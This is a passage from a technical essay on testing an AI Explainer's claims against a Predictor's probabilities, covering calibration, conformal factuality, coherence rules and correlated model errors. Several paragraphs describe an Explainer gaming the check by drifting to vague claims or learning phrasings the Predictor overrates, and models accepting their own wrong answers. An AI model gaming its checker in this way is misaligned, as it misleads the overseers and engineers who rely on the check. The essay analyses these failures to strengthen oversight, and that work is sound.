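Agreement is the worst method in the first two rows and by far the best in the third. The Qwen model's stated numbers and "True" probabilities were nearly all close to certainty, so they barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones. The other two models used the scale better, but each made fewer than ten mistakes, too few for precise comparisons.

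Agreement between samples can also mislead, because a model can make the same mistake every time. The extra samples unanimously supported four of DeepSeek's nine errors. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) studied this on a much larger scale, with 50 samples per question and 265,000 in all. On graduate-level science questions, at least 80% of the samples from OpenAI's GPT-4.1, a 2025 model, gave the same answer in 77% of cases, and that answer was wrong in 48% of those cases. The smaller GPT-4.1 mini, when told to reason step by step, was wrong in 28% of such cases. Ding also compared all three methods on 50 questions, and none was clearly best.

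The experiments closest to the claim-level check give the model a claim that somebody else wrote. In Wang, Khalid and colleagues (2026), *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency*, models judged claims from three fact-checking datasets. When Gemini 2.5 Pro stated its confidence in scientific claims, its expected calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy, was 23.5 percentage points. Wang and colleagues replaced the stated confidence with a score that combines the model's true/false probabilities with a test of its reasons. The model explains the claim once on the assumption that it is true and once on the assumption that it is false, and a second model scores how well the two explanations agree. If the claim is "The capital of Australia is Sydney", a well-informed model will mention Canberra both times. The combined score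 cut the gap to 12.9 points, which is a clear improvement, but an average error of that size would make a threshold of 0.95 almost meaningless.

Calibration figures are also hard to compare across studies. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Calibration Rankings Reverse*, point out that if two models always claim to be certain, the one that makes fewer mistakes will look better calibrated. When they compared models on questions that both got right or both got wrong, or adjusted for accuracy in other ways, the ranking often reversed. The same effect probably explains much of the Qwen model's calibration error of 0.78 for stated numbers, because SimpleQA is hard and a model that always says 100% has a calibration error equal to the share of its answers that are wrong.

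Training can improve or worsen calibration. Models are often overconfident, and reinforcement learning can make this worse, according to *Position* (2026), which argues for training models to be self-consistent. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026), fine-tuning for calibration reduced the expected calibration error of one agreement-based measure from 17.6 to 9.7 points on questions like those in training, and from 30.5 to 18.2 on other questions. Even after this training, the error was nearly twice as large on unfamiliar questions, where an explanation is probably most useful.

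A model may also have information that isn't reflected in its stated probability. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, asked models for the probability of a diagnosis and, in a separate conversation, for a decision about the same patient. The decision helped predict the true diagnosis even when the stated probability was taken into account, though only slightly for the strongest models. The stated probability therefore didn't contain everything the model had worked out about the diagnosis.

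### How wording and context shift the answer

If two sentences mean the same thing, a Predictor should give them the same probability. Meyer and colleagues kept each question and answer fixed and asked for the model's confidence in two other ways, by paraphrasing the request and by asking for the probability that the answer was wrong. The scores moved by 0.04 to 0.08 on average, and for 4% to 9% of the answers the score crossed a threshold of 0.8. If each claim in a five-claim explanation had the same chance of crossing, independently of the others, 18% to 38% of explanations would contain at least one claim whose result depended on how the checker asked.

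Other studies find smaller effects from rewording alone. In *Look It Up* (2025), the confidence levels that GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet stated under two equivalent prompts correlated at 0.84 to 0.88. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) reports that stated confidence is more sensitive to changes in the request for confidence than to changes in the question, and that small models are the least stable. But stability can be misleading. When Matta and colleagues paraphrased 1,500 questions, the agreement score moved by 0.16 on average, while the stated numbers barely moved, mostly because they were near 100% whatever the question.

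One practical reason to leave the explanation out of the query is that the surrounding text can matter more than the wording of the claim. *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (2026) found that prompts with cues about attitude raised models' stated confidence and weakened its connection to their internal probabilities. Telling the models to make the two match had no significant effect. *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models changed their judgements of what is true more readily when the prompt introduced unfamiliar, made-up assumptions than when it used familiar fiction. An Explainer with a novel theory of pump failure could easily supply such assumptions.

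The order of the evidence in the context can also cause problems. *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities* (2026) found that changing the order made a difference, while ordinary paraphrases made little. Logically, the order should be irrelevant, since swapping the two halves of "the pump passed its test and the seal is from batch 41" does not change whether it is true.

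Bengio and colleagues suggest testing a trained Predictor with paraphrases and translations. A checker could do this for each claim by getting the Predictor's probability for several versions and using the lowest. This would reject more true claims, but it would prevent a claim from passing just because the Predictor overrates one phrasing. The Explainer shouldn't choose the versions, since it might learn which phrasings the Predictor overrates.

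### Setting the threshold from labelled examples

A threshold of 0.95 is only as reliable as the probabilities it is applied to. *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees* (Mohri and Hashimoto, 2024) introduced conformal factuality, which avoids this problem by choosing the threshold from examples that people have labelled. The method needs a score for each claim, but the score can come from any source and doesn't have to be calibrated.

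Suppose a factory has 19 old explanations, and its engineers have marked every claim in them as true or false. For each explanation, the engineers find the lowest threshold at which all the claims that pass are true. This threshold must be above the score of every false claim, so it can be very low if the explanation has none. They then sort the 19 thresholds from lowest to highest and use the 18th, deleting every claim in a new explanation that scores below it.

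The new explanation also has a lowest safe threshold, which is unknown. If the new explanation is of the same kind as the old ones, its threshold is equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the order. In 18 of those places it is no higher than the chosen threshold, so the probability that every surviving claim is true is at least 90%. With n labelled explanations, choosing the threshold in place (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, limits the risk that any surviving claim is false to α. Unlike a fixed threshold for single claims, this method gives a guarantee for all the surviving claims together.

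The main assumption is exchangeability: the new explanation and the labelled ones were equally likely to come in any order. The labels must also be right. The 90% is an average over possible sets of labelled examples as well as over new explanations, so a factory with an unlucky set can do worse. In their experiments, Mohri and Hashimoto labelled 50 answers for each task and used half of them to set the threshold. The share of fully correct answers had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points.

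In a test on biographies by GPT-4, fewer than a third of the originals were free of false claims. Deleting low-scoring claims raised that share to about 80% while keeping around half of the claims. The method would still give its guarantee with random scores, but it would have to delete far more text. How much of the explanation remains therefore depends on the quality of the Predictor.

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, tested what happens when the assumptions fail, using models given reference texts. Thresholds set on GPT-4's claims sometimes fell short of the target on other models' claims, and the shortfall was large for mathematics problems. Accuracy also fell sharply when the researchers replaced some true claims with plausible false ones. Adding similar false claims to the labelled examples brought accuracy back to the target,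 but left many more answers empty. Continuing to train an Explainer to pass the check would cause the same kind of shift, because its new explanations would differ from the labelled ones.

More encouragingly, they found that asking a model for numeric scores worked better than asking it to answer true or false. They also found that small models trained to judge whether a text supports a claim did as well as large language models while using less than a hundredth of the computation.

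The guarantee also changes if the system withholds faulty explanations instead of deleting claims from them. With α = 0.1, at most 10% of all explanations are released with a false claim. But if only a quarter of explanations are released, up to 40% of those readers see could contain a false claim. To keep the risk for readers at 10%, the factory would need a much stricter threshold, or a separate set of labelled explanations that had passed.

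### What a high threshold costs

One way to choose t is to compare the harm of a false claim with the benefit of a true one. If a true claim is worth b and a false one does harm h, releasing a claim with probability p is worthwhile when pb > (1 − p)h, or

p > h / (h + b).

A threshold of 0.95 makes sense if a false claim does 19 times as much harm as a true one does good. For a threshold of 0.8, the ratio is 4. The 0.95 threshold might be justified if a false claim would lead an engineer to dismantle the wrong pump, but it is probably too strict for a list of things to inspect.

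Suppose P-12 has now failed. The Predictor gives a 70% chance that the seal caused the failure, 20% for the bearings, 6% for the motor and 4% for anything else. At a threshold of 0.95, no claim that picks just one of these passes. The claim "The seal, the bearings or the motor caused the failure" passes, at 0.96. But the engineer probably knew that already and needs to know where to look first.

If a claim A implies a vaguer claim B, then B is true whenever A is, so a consistent predictor gives B at least as high a probability. "The seal will fail in May" may get 0.03 while "The seal will fail eventually" gets 0.99. An Explainer under pressure to pass will therefore drift towards claims like "Seals wear out over time", which are true of every pump. Conformal factuality has the same weakness, because an answer with all its claims deleted contains no false ones and so counts as a success. Chen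 and colleagues found that high accuracy targets produced many such answers, and they recommend measuring accuracy only on answers that still contain claims.

Better methods can reduce the loss. *Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling* (2026) steers the model towards answers whose claims score well, instead of writing an answer and then deleting parts of it. Its answers stayed close to the accuracy target and were more useful, particularly when the claims depended heavily on each other. *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (2025) also handles dependent claims, by requiring the remaining claims to be coherent as well as true. Neither method allows an uncertain hypothesis to pass as a plain assertion, and neither should.

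### Matching words to numbers

Alternatively, the Explainer can hedge uncertain claims, and the checker can test whether each hedge fits. Each permitted hedge gets an agreed range of probabilities, say 0.6 to 0.9 for "probably" and 0.1 to 0.4 for "unlikely". The checker removes the hedge, gets the Predictor's probability Q for the remaining claim, and passes the sentence only if Q lies in the range. "The seal probably caused the failure" then passes at 0.70 and "It is unlikely that the bearings caused it" passes at 0.20, so the engineer learns what to inspect first.

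A range has an upper limit as well as a lower one, so unlike an ordinary threshold, it also catches claims that are too weak. For example, "The seal is probably from the recalled batch" fails because the Predictor gives the underlying claim a probability of 0.98, which is too high for "probably".

*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) asks models about their own answers on a finer scale of ten phrases, each covering a tenth of the range, including "Likely" for 0.6 to 0.7, "Highly likely" for 0.8 to 0.9 and "Almost certain" for 0.9 to 1. That may be too fine for the claim-level check, since Q is only an approximation. If Q can be off by δ, Bengio and colleagues recommend shrinking the range by δ at each end, so that the posterior lies in the full range whenever Q lies in the smaller one. With δ = 0.04, a claim marked "Likely" would pass only if Q were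 between 0.64 and 0.66, and with δ = 0.05 almost nothing would pass. In Meyer and colleagues' experiment, rewording alone moved the scores by about that much. With δ = 0.05, a range of 0.6 to 0.9 would shrink to 0.65 to 0.85, which is still usable.

The scale works only if readers know it. Someone who takes "probably" to mean 95% will be misled by a sentence that passed at 0.70. Printing the number next to the word would help, although Meyer and colleagues warn that people may put too much trust in a precise number. Words such as "may" and "could" also need a range, or the Explainer should not be allowed to use them. If "could" covers everything from 0 to 1, the Explainer can write "The night shift could have run the pump dry" and pass with a probability of 0.04.

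A fixed scale also lets the factory check the hedges against outcomes. After a year of repairs, the factory can count how many of the causes that the system called "probable" turned out to be right. If the share is between 60% and 90%, the word is accurate on average. If it is 40%, the system has used the word too readily, even if every sentence passed its check at the time.

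## Testing whether the claims fit together and support the conclusion

So far the check has looked at one claim at a time. Suppose an explanation of P-12's condition contains ten claims and the Predictor gives each of them 0.95, so they all pass. If the claims are independent, meaning that the truth of some has no bearing on the probability of the others, the chance that all ten are true is 0.95¹⁰, or about 0.60. Four in ten such explanations would contain a false claim. (Conformal factuality avoids this problem by setting its threshold for whole explanations, but it needs labelled examples.)

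### How small doubts add up

Claims about one pump are rarely independent. Without that assumption, the ten probabilities only narrow the answer to a range. If claim i has probability pᵢ, the chance that at least one claim is false can't exceed the sum of the individual chances, 1 − pᵢ. The claims also can't all be true more often than the least likely of them is true. So

1 − Σ(1 − pᵢ) ≤ P(all true) ≤ the smallest pᵢ,

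which for ten claims at 0.95 gives a range from 0.50 to 0.95.

The top of the range applies if the claims are either all true or all false. For example, all ten might come from one maintenance file that has a 5% chance of belonging to another pump. The bottom applies if no two claims are false together, as when a clerk makes one typing error on half of all ten-line forms and none on the rest. The expected number of false claims is one half in both cases, but the wrong file would make all ten claims false in 5% of explanations, while errors like the clerk's would make one claim false in half of them.

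The same arithmetic limits what an explanation can prove. *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (Dragonevskiy, 2026) restates a result by the philosophers Patrick Suppes and Ernest Adams. If a conclusion follows logically from some premises, its uncertainty (1 minus its probability) is at most the sum of theirs. So if a proof that the pump is safe to run uses ten premises, each with a probability of 0.95, they guarantee only that the conclusion's probability is at least 0.50.

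One response is a stricter threshold. Requiring 0.995 from each of ten claims ensures a joint probability of at least 0.95, but it would reject many useful claims. It seems better to get the joint probability from the Predictor. The query language that Bengio and colleagues define allows statements joined by "and", so the checker could ask about all ten claims at once. They expect queries in practice to pair a short statement with a context that can be longer, though, and that suits multiplying conditional probabilities:

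Q(c₁ | x) × Q(c₂ | x, c₁) × … × Q(cₖ | x, c₁, …, cₖ₋₁).

Adding the earlier claims to the context is correct here because the product also includes the probability that they are true. For the story in which the night shift ran the pump dry and damaged the seal, the product is 0.04 × 0.96, or about 0.04. For the ten claims from one file, it is 0.95 × 1 × … × 1 = 0.95, because the file belongs to the right pump if the first claim is true.

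### Contradictory claims that all pass

Suppose k claims contradict each other, so that they can't all be true. The chance that at least one is false is then 1, and the sum of their individual chances of being false must be at least 1. If every claim passes at threshold t, each has a chance of at most 1 − t of being false. So k(1 − t) ≥ 1, or

k ≥ 1 / (1 − t).

At a threshold of 0.95, a contradictory set can pass only if it has at least 20 claims. The minimum is 5 claims at 0.8 and 100 at 0.99. Two claims that contradict each other cannot both pass at a threshold above 0.5. These limits assume that the Predictor is coherent, meaning that its probabilities for different statements could all come from a single probability distribution.

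A set of exactly 20 claims can pass even when one of them must be false. Suppose a factory's engineers know that one of its 20 pumps has a cracked seal, but not which one. "The seal in P-1 is sound" has a probability of 0.95, and so does the same claim about each of the other pumps. An explanation that lists all 20 claims therefore passes.

This is a small version of the lottery paradox, which the philosopher Henry Kyburg introduced in 1961. In a lottery with many tickets and one winner, it seems reasonable to believe of each ticket that it will lose, but not that they will all lose. The preface paradox, which David Makinson described in 1965, raises a similar problem without a lottery. *Are there counterexamples to the consistency principle?* (Littlejohn, 2024) gives a version in which friends each write an interesting fact in a visitor's book, until the last one writes that an earlier entry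 is mistaken. Every entry may deserve belief, including the last. Similarly, an Explainer could make 59 independent claims, each with a probability of 0.95, and then add "At least one of these claims is false", which also has a probability of about 0.95 and so passes too.

Both paradoxes are problems for the view that believing something just means being confident enough of it. Hawthorne and Bovens (1999), in *The preface, the lottery, and the logic of belief*, trace this view to John Locke and use the paradoxes to work out how belief relates to degrees of confidence. The claim-level check applies this view to what a system may assert. *Logical questions behind the lottery and preface paradoxes* (2012) argues that joining separately acceptable conclusions into one is unreliable, and that it can sometimes be rational to keep a set of beliefs that contradict each other. Both lessons also apply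 to the check.

A checker that rejected every contradictory explanation would therefore be too strict. The warning at the end of the 59 claims is honest and worth keeping. For a text that long, the expected number of false claims, about three, is probably more informative than the joint probability. The list of twenty sound seals needs a different remedy, which is to state that one of them is cracked.

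The lottery also shows that a high probability may not be enough to justify asserting a claim. People are reluctant to say flatly that a ticket will lose before they have seen the draw, however long the odds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Paradoxes* reports one explanation, that people who assert something present themselves as knowing it. Similarly, "The seal in P-1 is sound" could get a high probability only because most pumps have sound seals, but a reader would probably assume that somebody had inspected the seal.

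### Five rules that connect the probabilities

Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that their Predictor will never represent a consistent probability distribution exactly. A checker can look for inconsistencies by asking related questions separately and comparing the answers. The answers in this table's third column are made up, and each breaks the rule beside it.

| Rule | What it requires | Answers that break it |
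|---|---|---|
| Negation | Q(a) + Q(not a) = 1 | The seal is from batch 41: 0.98. It is not from batch 41: 0.30. |
| Conjunction | Q(a) + Q(b) − 1 ≤ Q(a and b) ≤ the smaller of Q(a) and Q(b) | The seal is from batch 41: 0.97. It dates from 2024: 0.97. Both: 0.01. |
| Chain rule | Q(a and b) = Q(a) × Q(b given a) | The bearings are worn: 0.5. The motor overheats, given worn bearings: 0.9. Both: 0.2. |
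| Total probability | Q(y) = Q(y given a) × Q(a) + Q(y given not a) × Q(not a) | The probabilities for the seal imply a 33% chance of failure. The direct answer is 60%. |
| Bayes' rule | Q(a given y) = Q(y given a) × Q(a) / Q(y) | A cracked casing causes failure 90% of the time, but only 1 pump in 1,000 has one, and 10% of pumps fail. A cracked casing, given failure: 0.9. |

The negation rule detects a tendency to agree with whatever statement is in the query. It requires one extra query per claim, and it is especially useful here because the claim-level check normally tests only the version of the claim that the Explainer wrote.

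The conjunction rule can expose conflicts between claims. If batch 41 dates from 2025, the seal can't both belong to it and date from 2024. Suppose the Predictor gives each of these two claims a probability of 0.97 separately. The rule then requires a probability of at least 0.94 that both are true. If the Predictor detects the conflict only when the claims are presented together, it will give the combination a probability near 0, which shows that at least one of the separate probabilities was too high. The rule also sets an upper limit on the combined probability, which catches the opposite mistake of giving a detailed story a higher probability than one of its parts.

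When the Predictor's probabilities violate the chain rule, it has often handled a supposition badly, for example by largely ignoring an assumption stated in the context. The checker needs to know this before relying on joint probabilities it calculates by multiplying. The total probability rule compares the conclusion with the reasons, so it is the most direct test of whether the number is consistent with the explanation.

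Bayes' rule follows from applying the chain rule in both orders, and it matters for explanations that reason backwards from a failure to its cause. The correct probability of a cracked casing given a failure is the chance of failure given a crack (0.9) times the chance of a crack (0.001), divided by the overall chance of failure (0.1), which gives 0.009. Answering 0.9 confuses the chance of failure given a crack with the chance of a crack given failure.

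A single number can summarise all such violations. In the 1930s, the mathematician Bruno de Finetti proved that a set of probabilities is coherent exactly when no set of bets priced at those probabilities guarantees a profit. A set of bets that does guarantee a profit is called a Dutch book. Andrews and Sarkar (2026) apply this to models' forecasts of stock returns in *Dutch Books for Language Models*. In one example, a model gave two neighbouring ranges of returns probabilities of 0.4000 and 0.3833, but gave the combined range 0.8167 instead of their sum, 0.7833. Someone who buys a third of a unit of the bet on each smaller range and sells a third of a unit of the bet on the combined range makes about 0.011 per unit staked, whatever the stock does.

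The largest guaranteed profit, their measure of incoherence, equals the smallest δ for which some coherent set of probabilities has every probability within δ of the original. The rule about contradictory claims therefore changes for an imperfect Predictor. If each probability is at most δ away from a coherent one, a contradictory set can pass if it has k ≥ 1 / (1 − t + δ) claims. At a threshold t of 0.95, the minimum falls from 20 claims to 15 if δ is 0.02, and to 4 if δ is 0.2.

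Testing a long list of statements for full coherence is NP-complete, as Dragonevskiy notes, so no known method is fast in every case. Testing pairs and triples is easy, however, and even ten claims have only 1,024 combinations of true and false. It is harder to know which combinations are possible. Andrews and Sarkar knew the logical relations between the ranges they chose, but someone has to discover the relations between an explanation's claims, such as that batch 41 can't date from 2024.

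### Testing whether a claim supports the conclusion

An explanation also implies that its claims make a difference to the conclusion. The obvious test is to add a claim to the context and see how far the answer moves. Let z be "The seal is from the recalled batch" and y be "P-12 will fail within the year". The Predictor gives

Q(z) = 0.98, Q(y | z) = 0.333 and Q(y | not z) = 0.059,

and so Q(y) = 0.328, as before. Adding z to the context moves the answer from 0.328 to 0.333. By this test the recalled seal hardly matters, although it multiplies the odds of failure by 8.

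The test fails because the Predictor was already nearly sure of z, so its answer of 0.328 already took the recall into account. Rearranging the total probability rule gives

Q(y | z) − Q(y) = (1 − Q(z)) × (Q(y | z) − Q(y | not z)).

Any claim that passes at a threshold of 0.95 has 1 − Q(z) ≤ 0.05, so adding it to the context can't move the answer by more than 0.05. This test therefore works worst on the claims that pass the claim-level check. Such small changes are also hard to measure, because rewording a request can shift a model's answer by about as much, as Meyer and colleagues found.

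Philosophers call this the problem of old evidence, which Clark Glymour raised in 1980. Astronomers had known since the nineteenth century that Mercury's orbit shifts slightly more than Newton's theory predicts. When general relativity accounted for the extra shift in 1915, physicists took this as strong evidence for the theory. But if evidence supports a theory only by raising its probability, a fact everyone is already certain of can't support any theory.

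Comparing z with not-z avoids the problem. The difference between 0.333 and 0.059 is about 0.27, and it doesn't shrink as Q(z) approaches 1. For rare events, comparing odds is better. A claim that raises the chance of an explosion from 0.0001 to 0.001 adds less than a thousandth to the probability but multiplies the odds by about ten.

If the training data contain z as a direct measurement, the posterior probability of z is 1, and Q(y | not z) has no correct value because Bengio and colleagues define the posterior only for contexts that are possible given the data. The network would still return a number, but the training target would not determine what it should be. The checker could instead ask about an otherwise similar pump with an ordinary seal.

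Even when not-z is possible, supposing it may cast doubt on the other claims. If the paperwork is wrong about the seal, perhaps it is also wrong about the pressure test. The checker should therefore hold the other claims fixed, as in the calculation above. "Not from the recalled batch" also covers unlikely possibilities such as a counterfeit seal, which could be even worse than a recalled one. A specific alternative, such as "The seal is from an ordinary batch", makes the comparison clearer.

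Holding the other claims fixed can also hide support. Suppose an explanation cites two gauges that both show low pressure. With one reading fixed, the other may barely change the probability of a failure, so each claim looks irrelevant even though together they are the main reason to expect one. The checker should also test such claims as a group, by comparing the case where both gauges show low pressure with the case where neither does.

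It also matters whether a claim makes the conclusion more or less likely. In "The pump will probably fail because it passed its test", the two claims are related, but passing the test makes failure less likely. Even when a claim supports the answer, a different kind of test is needed to show that it helped produce the answer.

### Does a bad rationale have to be inconsistent?

According to Bengio and colleagues, a rationale that looks plausible but doesn't support its conclusion "must violate the probabilistic consistency constraints" among the probabilities of its statements, so the training objective penalises it. If that were right, a separate test of whether the claims support the conclusion would be unnecessary.

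A simple counterexample is an explanation that says P-12 may fail because it is green. Let g be "P-12 is green", and suppose that Q(g) = 0.99 and that colour has nothing to do with failure, so Q(y | g) = Q(y | not g) = 0.328. Then:

- Total probability holds, because 0.99 × 0.328 + 0.01 × 0.328 = 0.328.
- By the chain rule, the pump is green and fails with a probability of 0.325, which lies within the conjunction limits of 0.318 and 0.328.
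- Bayes' rule gives Q(g | y) = 0.99, so learning that the pump failed rightly says nothing about its colour.

These probabilities don't break any rule. A perfect Bayesian posterior would give the same pattern, so the training objective would be zero regardless of the explanation's content. Developers could also reward the Explainer for proposing statements that improve the answer, which would favour statements about the seal over statements about the paint. This would be a sensible addition, but the explanation about paint would still be consistent.

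The argument is sound for a different kind of bad rationale. Suppose an explanation gives a 95% chance that the bearings are worn and a 90% chance that worn bearings will cause a failure within the year, and then puts the chance of failure at 10%. By total probability, it must be at least 0.95 × 0.9, or about 86%. This is close to the case that worries Bengio and colleagues most, in which a chain of plausible steps ends in a harm estimate that is far too low. If the system calculates its estimate from the steps, the estimate can't be wrong unless the probability of some step is wrong. (All the steps can still be wrong in a consistent way.)

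Irrelevant claims escape because "because" never became a claim. The splitter could turn it into two statements about the posterior, of the kind that Bengio and colleagues show to be definitely true or false:

- Given that P-12 is green, its probability of failing within the year is above 0.3.
- Given that P-12 is not green, that probability is below 0.1.

The second statement is false, so an accurate Predictor would give it a low probability and the explanation would fail. The corresponding statements about the recalled seal would both pass. Many explanations just list facts under a number, without a word like "because". Readers will assume that these facts are reasons, so the checker should test whether each one supports the number, unless the text clearly marks it as background.

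### How well language models follow the rules

Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, tested eight language models on groups of related forecasting questions. They asked each question separately and counted a violation if the answers were at least as inconsistent as giving a statement a probability of 0.5 and its negation 0.6. The table shows the results for o1-mini, one of the best reasoning models at the time.

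| Rule | Violations, questions from forecasting sites | Violations, questions from news articles |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | 58% | 52% |
| Same probability for a paraphrase | 56% | 53% |
| Conjunction | 24% | 23% |
| Chain rule, two statements | 41% | 66% |
| Chain rule, three statements | 30% | 54% |
| Total probability | 47% | 45% |

Models probably do best on the conjunction rule because it allows a range of answers, while the others require an exact value. The models date from 2024, so these rates are out of date, but the comparison between rules should stay useful for longer. Across models, violations of the two-statement chain rule correlated with worse Brier scores at 0.92 on one set of questions and 0.71 on the other. The correlations were 0.60 and −0.36 for negation, and 0.20 and −0.11 for total probability. They are rough because there were so few models, but they suggest that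 a model's handling of suppositions is a better guide to its accuracy than its handling of "not".

Newer models vary widely in how coherent their probabilities are. Andrews and Sarkar asked 15 of them, including Claude Fable 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, for the probability that a stock's next daily return would fall in various ranges. They asked 14 questions for each of 100 combinations of stock and date, each in a separate conversation. The average guaranteed profit per unit staked ran from 0.002 for OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2. If the same errors applied to the claims in an explanation, a contradictory set would still need at least 20 claims for all of them to pass at 0.95 with the most coherent model, but only 5 with the least coherent. The more coherent models also tended to forecast better, with a rank correlation of 0.91.

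Explanations are probably harder than these basic questions because their claims are more closely connected. When Andrews and Sarkar added questions that linked two stocks or several days, GPT-OSS-120B became less coherent. Irrelevant remarks could also increase incoherence by an order of magnitude. The worst were a user's guess of "around 70%" and a note expressing optimism. Averaging repeated answers helped little because 95% of the answers were identical all five times.

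Asking about all 14 ranges in one query made the incoherence almost disappear. A checker could likewise submit the claims, their negations and their combinations together. But this may partly defeat the purpose, because a model that sees related questions together can make its answers consistent without making any of them more accurate. Separate queries seem better for finding errors, and a joint query seems better for producing the system's final probabilities.

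*Beyond Calibration* (Li, He and Li, 2026) tested Jev, a commercial model that, like the Predictor, returns a probability instead of text. Jev was given 160 short texts, each with exactly one of three labels, and asked about every label in several ways. The probabilities of a statement and its negation should sum to 1, and Jev's sums were off by 0.064 on average. The language model Qwen3.8-27B was off by 0.122 when it stated its probabilities, and by 0.293 when Li and colleagues calculated them from its next-word probabilities.

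Jev's probabilities for the three labels added up to 1.14 on average, so it tends to overrate claims, and a claim-level check that used its probabilities would accept too many. Qwen's next-word probabilities added up to only 0.71. In 196 of 480 cases they were below 0.5 for both a statement and its negation, so a check that used them would reject many true claims.

Jev's errors were also largest where it was unsure. The average gap was 0.142 when it gave a statement a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, but only 0.018 when the probability was at least 0.9 or at most 0.1. This is encouraging for a check that passes only claims with high probabilities, but the pattern doesn't hold for every system. Qwen's next-word probabilities were nearly as inconsistent near 0 or 1 as they were in between. Some models follow this rule much more closely. Li and colleagues cite a study in which GPT-5's probabilities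 for a statement and its negation added up to almost exactly 1.

Imitating text may cause some of the incoherence. Dragonevskiy gives a simple proof. Suppose half the writers in the training data assert a claim, half deny it, and the two groups write in different styles. A model that imitates them perfectly might give the claim a probability of 0.7 when the question is in one style and 0.3 when it is in the other. More data won't change this, because the style does predict what the writer will say. The Scientist AI should help here because it separates a claim from the fact that someone made it, and the style of a question is not evidence about whether the claim is true.

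### Why coherence is not enough

A predictor can pass all these tests even if its probabilities are uninformative. Li and colleagues point out that a model satisfies all their rules if it gives each of their three labels a probability of 1/3 and each negation 2/3. Paleka and colleagues similarly note that answering 50% to everything satisfies the rules for negation, paraphrases and total probability.

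This has happened in training. Dragonevskiy trained small language models with a penalty equal to the profit a simulated trader could make from their answers. The penalty reduced violations of the negation rule by a factor of about a hundred, but in half the runs the model gave uninformative answers. Adding a calibration term fixed this. In tests on a larger, 7-billion-parameter model, near-zero incoherence accompanied near-total confidence on most questions. A coherence score therefore means little without an accuracy score.

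When a joint check fails, the checker can repair the probabilities instead of rejecting the explanation. Suppose the Predictor gives a claim 0.98 and its negation 0.10. The nearest coherent pair is 0.94 and 0.06. If the claim is true, the two Brier scores add up to 0.0104 before the repair and 0.0072 after it. If the claim is false, the total falls from 1.7704 to 1.7672. Moving to the nearest coherent probabilities improves the total score whatever turns out to be true.

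However, the guarantee covers only the total score. If the claim is true, its own score worsens from 0.0004 to 0.0036. This may help explain why Paleka and colleagues found that repairing a model's forecasts in a similar way made them more consistent on the rules involved, but not reliably more accurate or more consistent on other rules. A repair can still change the result of the claim-level check. With a threshold of 0.95, the claim passes at its original probability of 0.98 but fails at its repaired probability of 0.94.

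## False claims that the predictor also believes

Every test so far except conformal factuality compares an explanation with the Predictor's own probabilities. Suppose the supplier's data sheet overstates the heat that P-12's seal can stand, and every manual in the training data repeats the figure. The Explainer then writes the false claim "Heat did not damage the seal." The Predictor gives this claim 0.97 and its negation 0.03, and the claim fits the rest of the explanation, so the explanation passes. This is a shared error, in which a false claim passes because the Predictor makes the same mistake as the Explainer.

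When the data support a false claim, as forged paperwork can, even an exact posterior would be wrong, and only new data can help. Sometimes the data contain the correction, perhaps in an obscure service bulletin. The exact posterior might then give the claim a probability of 0.4 while the network, which approximates it poorly, still gives 0.97, an error that more training could fix.

How much the check helps depends on how often the Predictor accepts the Explainer's false claims. Suppose 10% of the Explainer's claims are false and the Predictor accepts 95% of the true ones. If it accepts only 5% of the false ones, about 0.6% of the accepted claims are false. If it accepts 71% of the false ones, the figure is 7.7%, hardly better than the 10% with no check.

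Nothing in the Scientist AI design makes the lower figure especially likely. The Explainer is part of the same training procedure as the Predictor, and Bengio and colleagues describe it as a way to save computation, "not an independent source of truth".

### How often models make the same mistakes

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the wrong options. In a second collection of 349 models, the average was 42%, compared with 13% for random choice.

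Models from the same company shared more errors. So did more accurate models, even when they had different makers and architectures, so better models may not bring more independent mistakes. One pair from different companies, with no publicly stated connection, gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong. (Some of the agreement may come from faulty answer keys, since good models will agree on a right answer that the key marks as wrong.)

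More recent results are similar. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that failed a question picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. In a check he calls exploratory, Ding found that smaller GPT and Claude models chose the same wrong answers more often than they would by chance.

Models seem to do even worse when they judge their own answers. In *Verification Mirage*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had six models answer questions about medical images and then judge their answers in a new conversation. On average, they accepted 71% of their own wrong answers. Each model also judged wrong answers from all six without knowing which model had written them. The odds of accepting a wrong answer were 2.3 to 8.5 times as high when the judge had written it, after adjusting for how lenient each judge was and how convincing each model's errors were.

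When the models worked through a question again without seeing their earlier mistake, they still repeated it or gave a compatible answer 79% of the time. Leaving the explanation out of the query is sensible, but it doesn't make the Predictor's errors independent of the Explainer's. The 71% figure is probably too high for most uses, because these were fairly small open-weight models and because, in a comparison of five models, false acceptance was 22 to 34 percentage points lower on general questions than on medical ones.

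The evidence is more mixed for stronger models. Of the three 2025 models that checked mathematical solutions in *Hard2Verify* (2025), Gemini 2.5 Pro was worst at catching errors in its own work. But GPT-5 also did worst on Gemini's solutions, so those errors may simply have been hard to spot.

*How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026) suggests that whether a model catches an error depends more on how plausible the error seems to it than on who wrote it. When a model checked wrong answers that it hadn't written, it changed 99% of the answers unrelated to the question but only 75% of those hardest to reject. A model's own mistakes are hard for it to catch because it usually finds them plausible. An Explainer from another company would cause the same problem if it learned what the Predictor finds plausible.

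### What selection does to calibration

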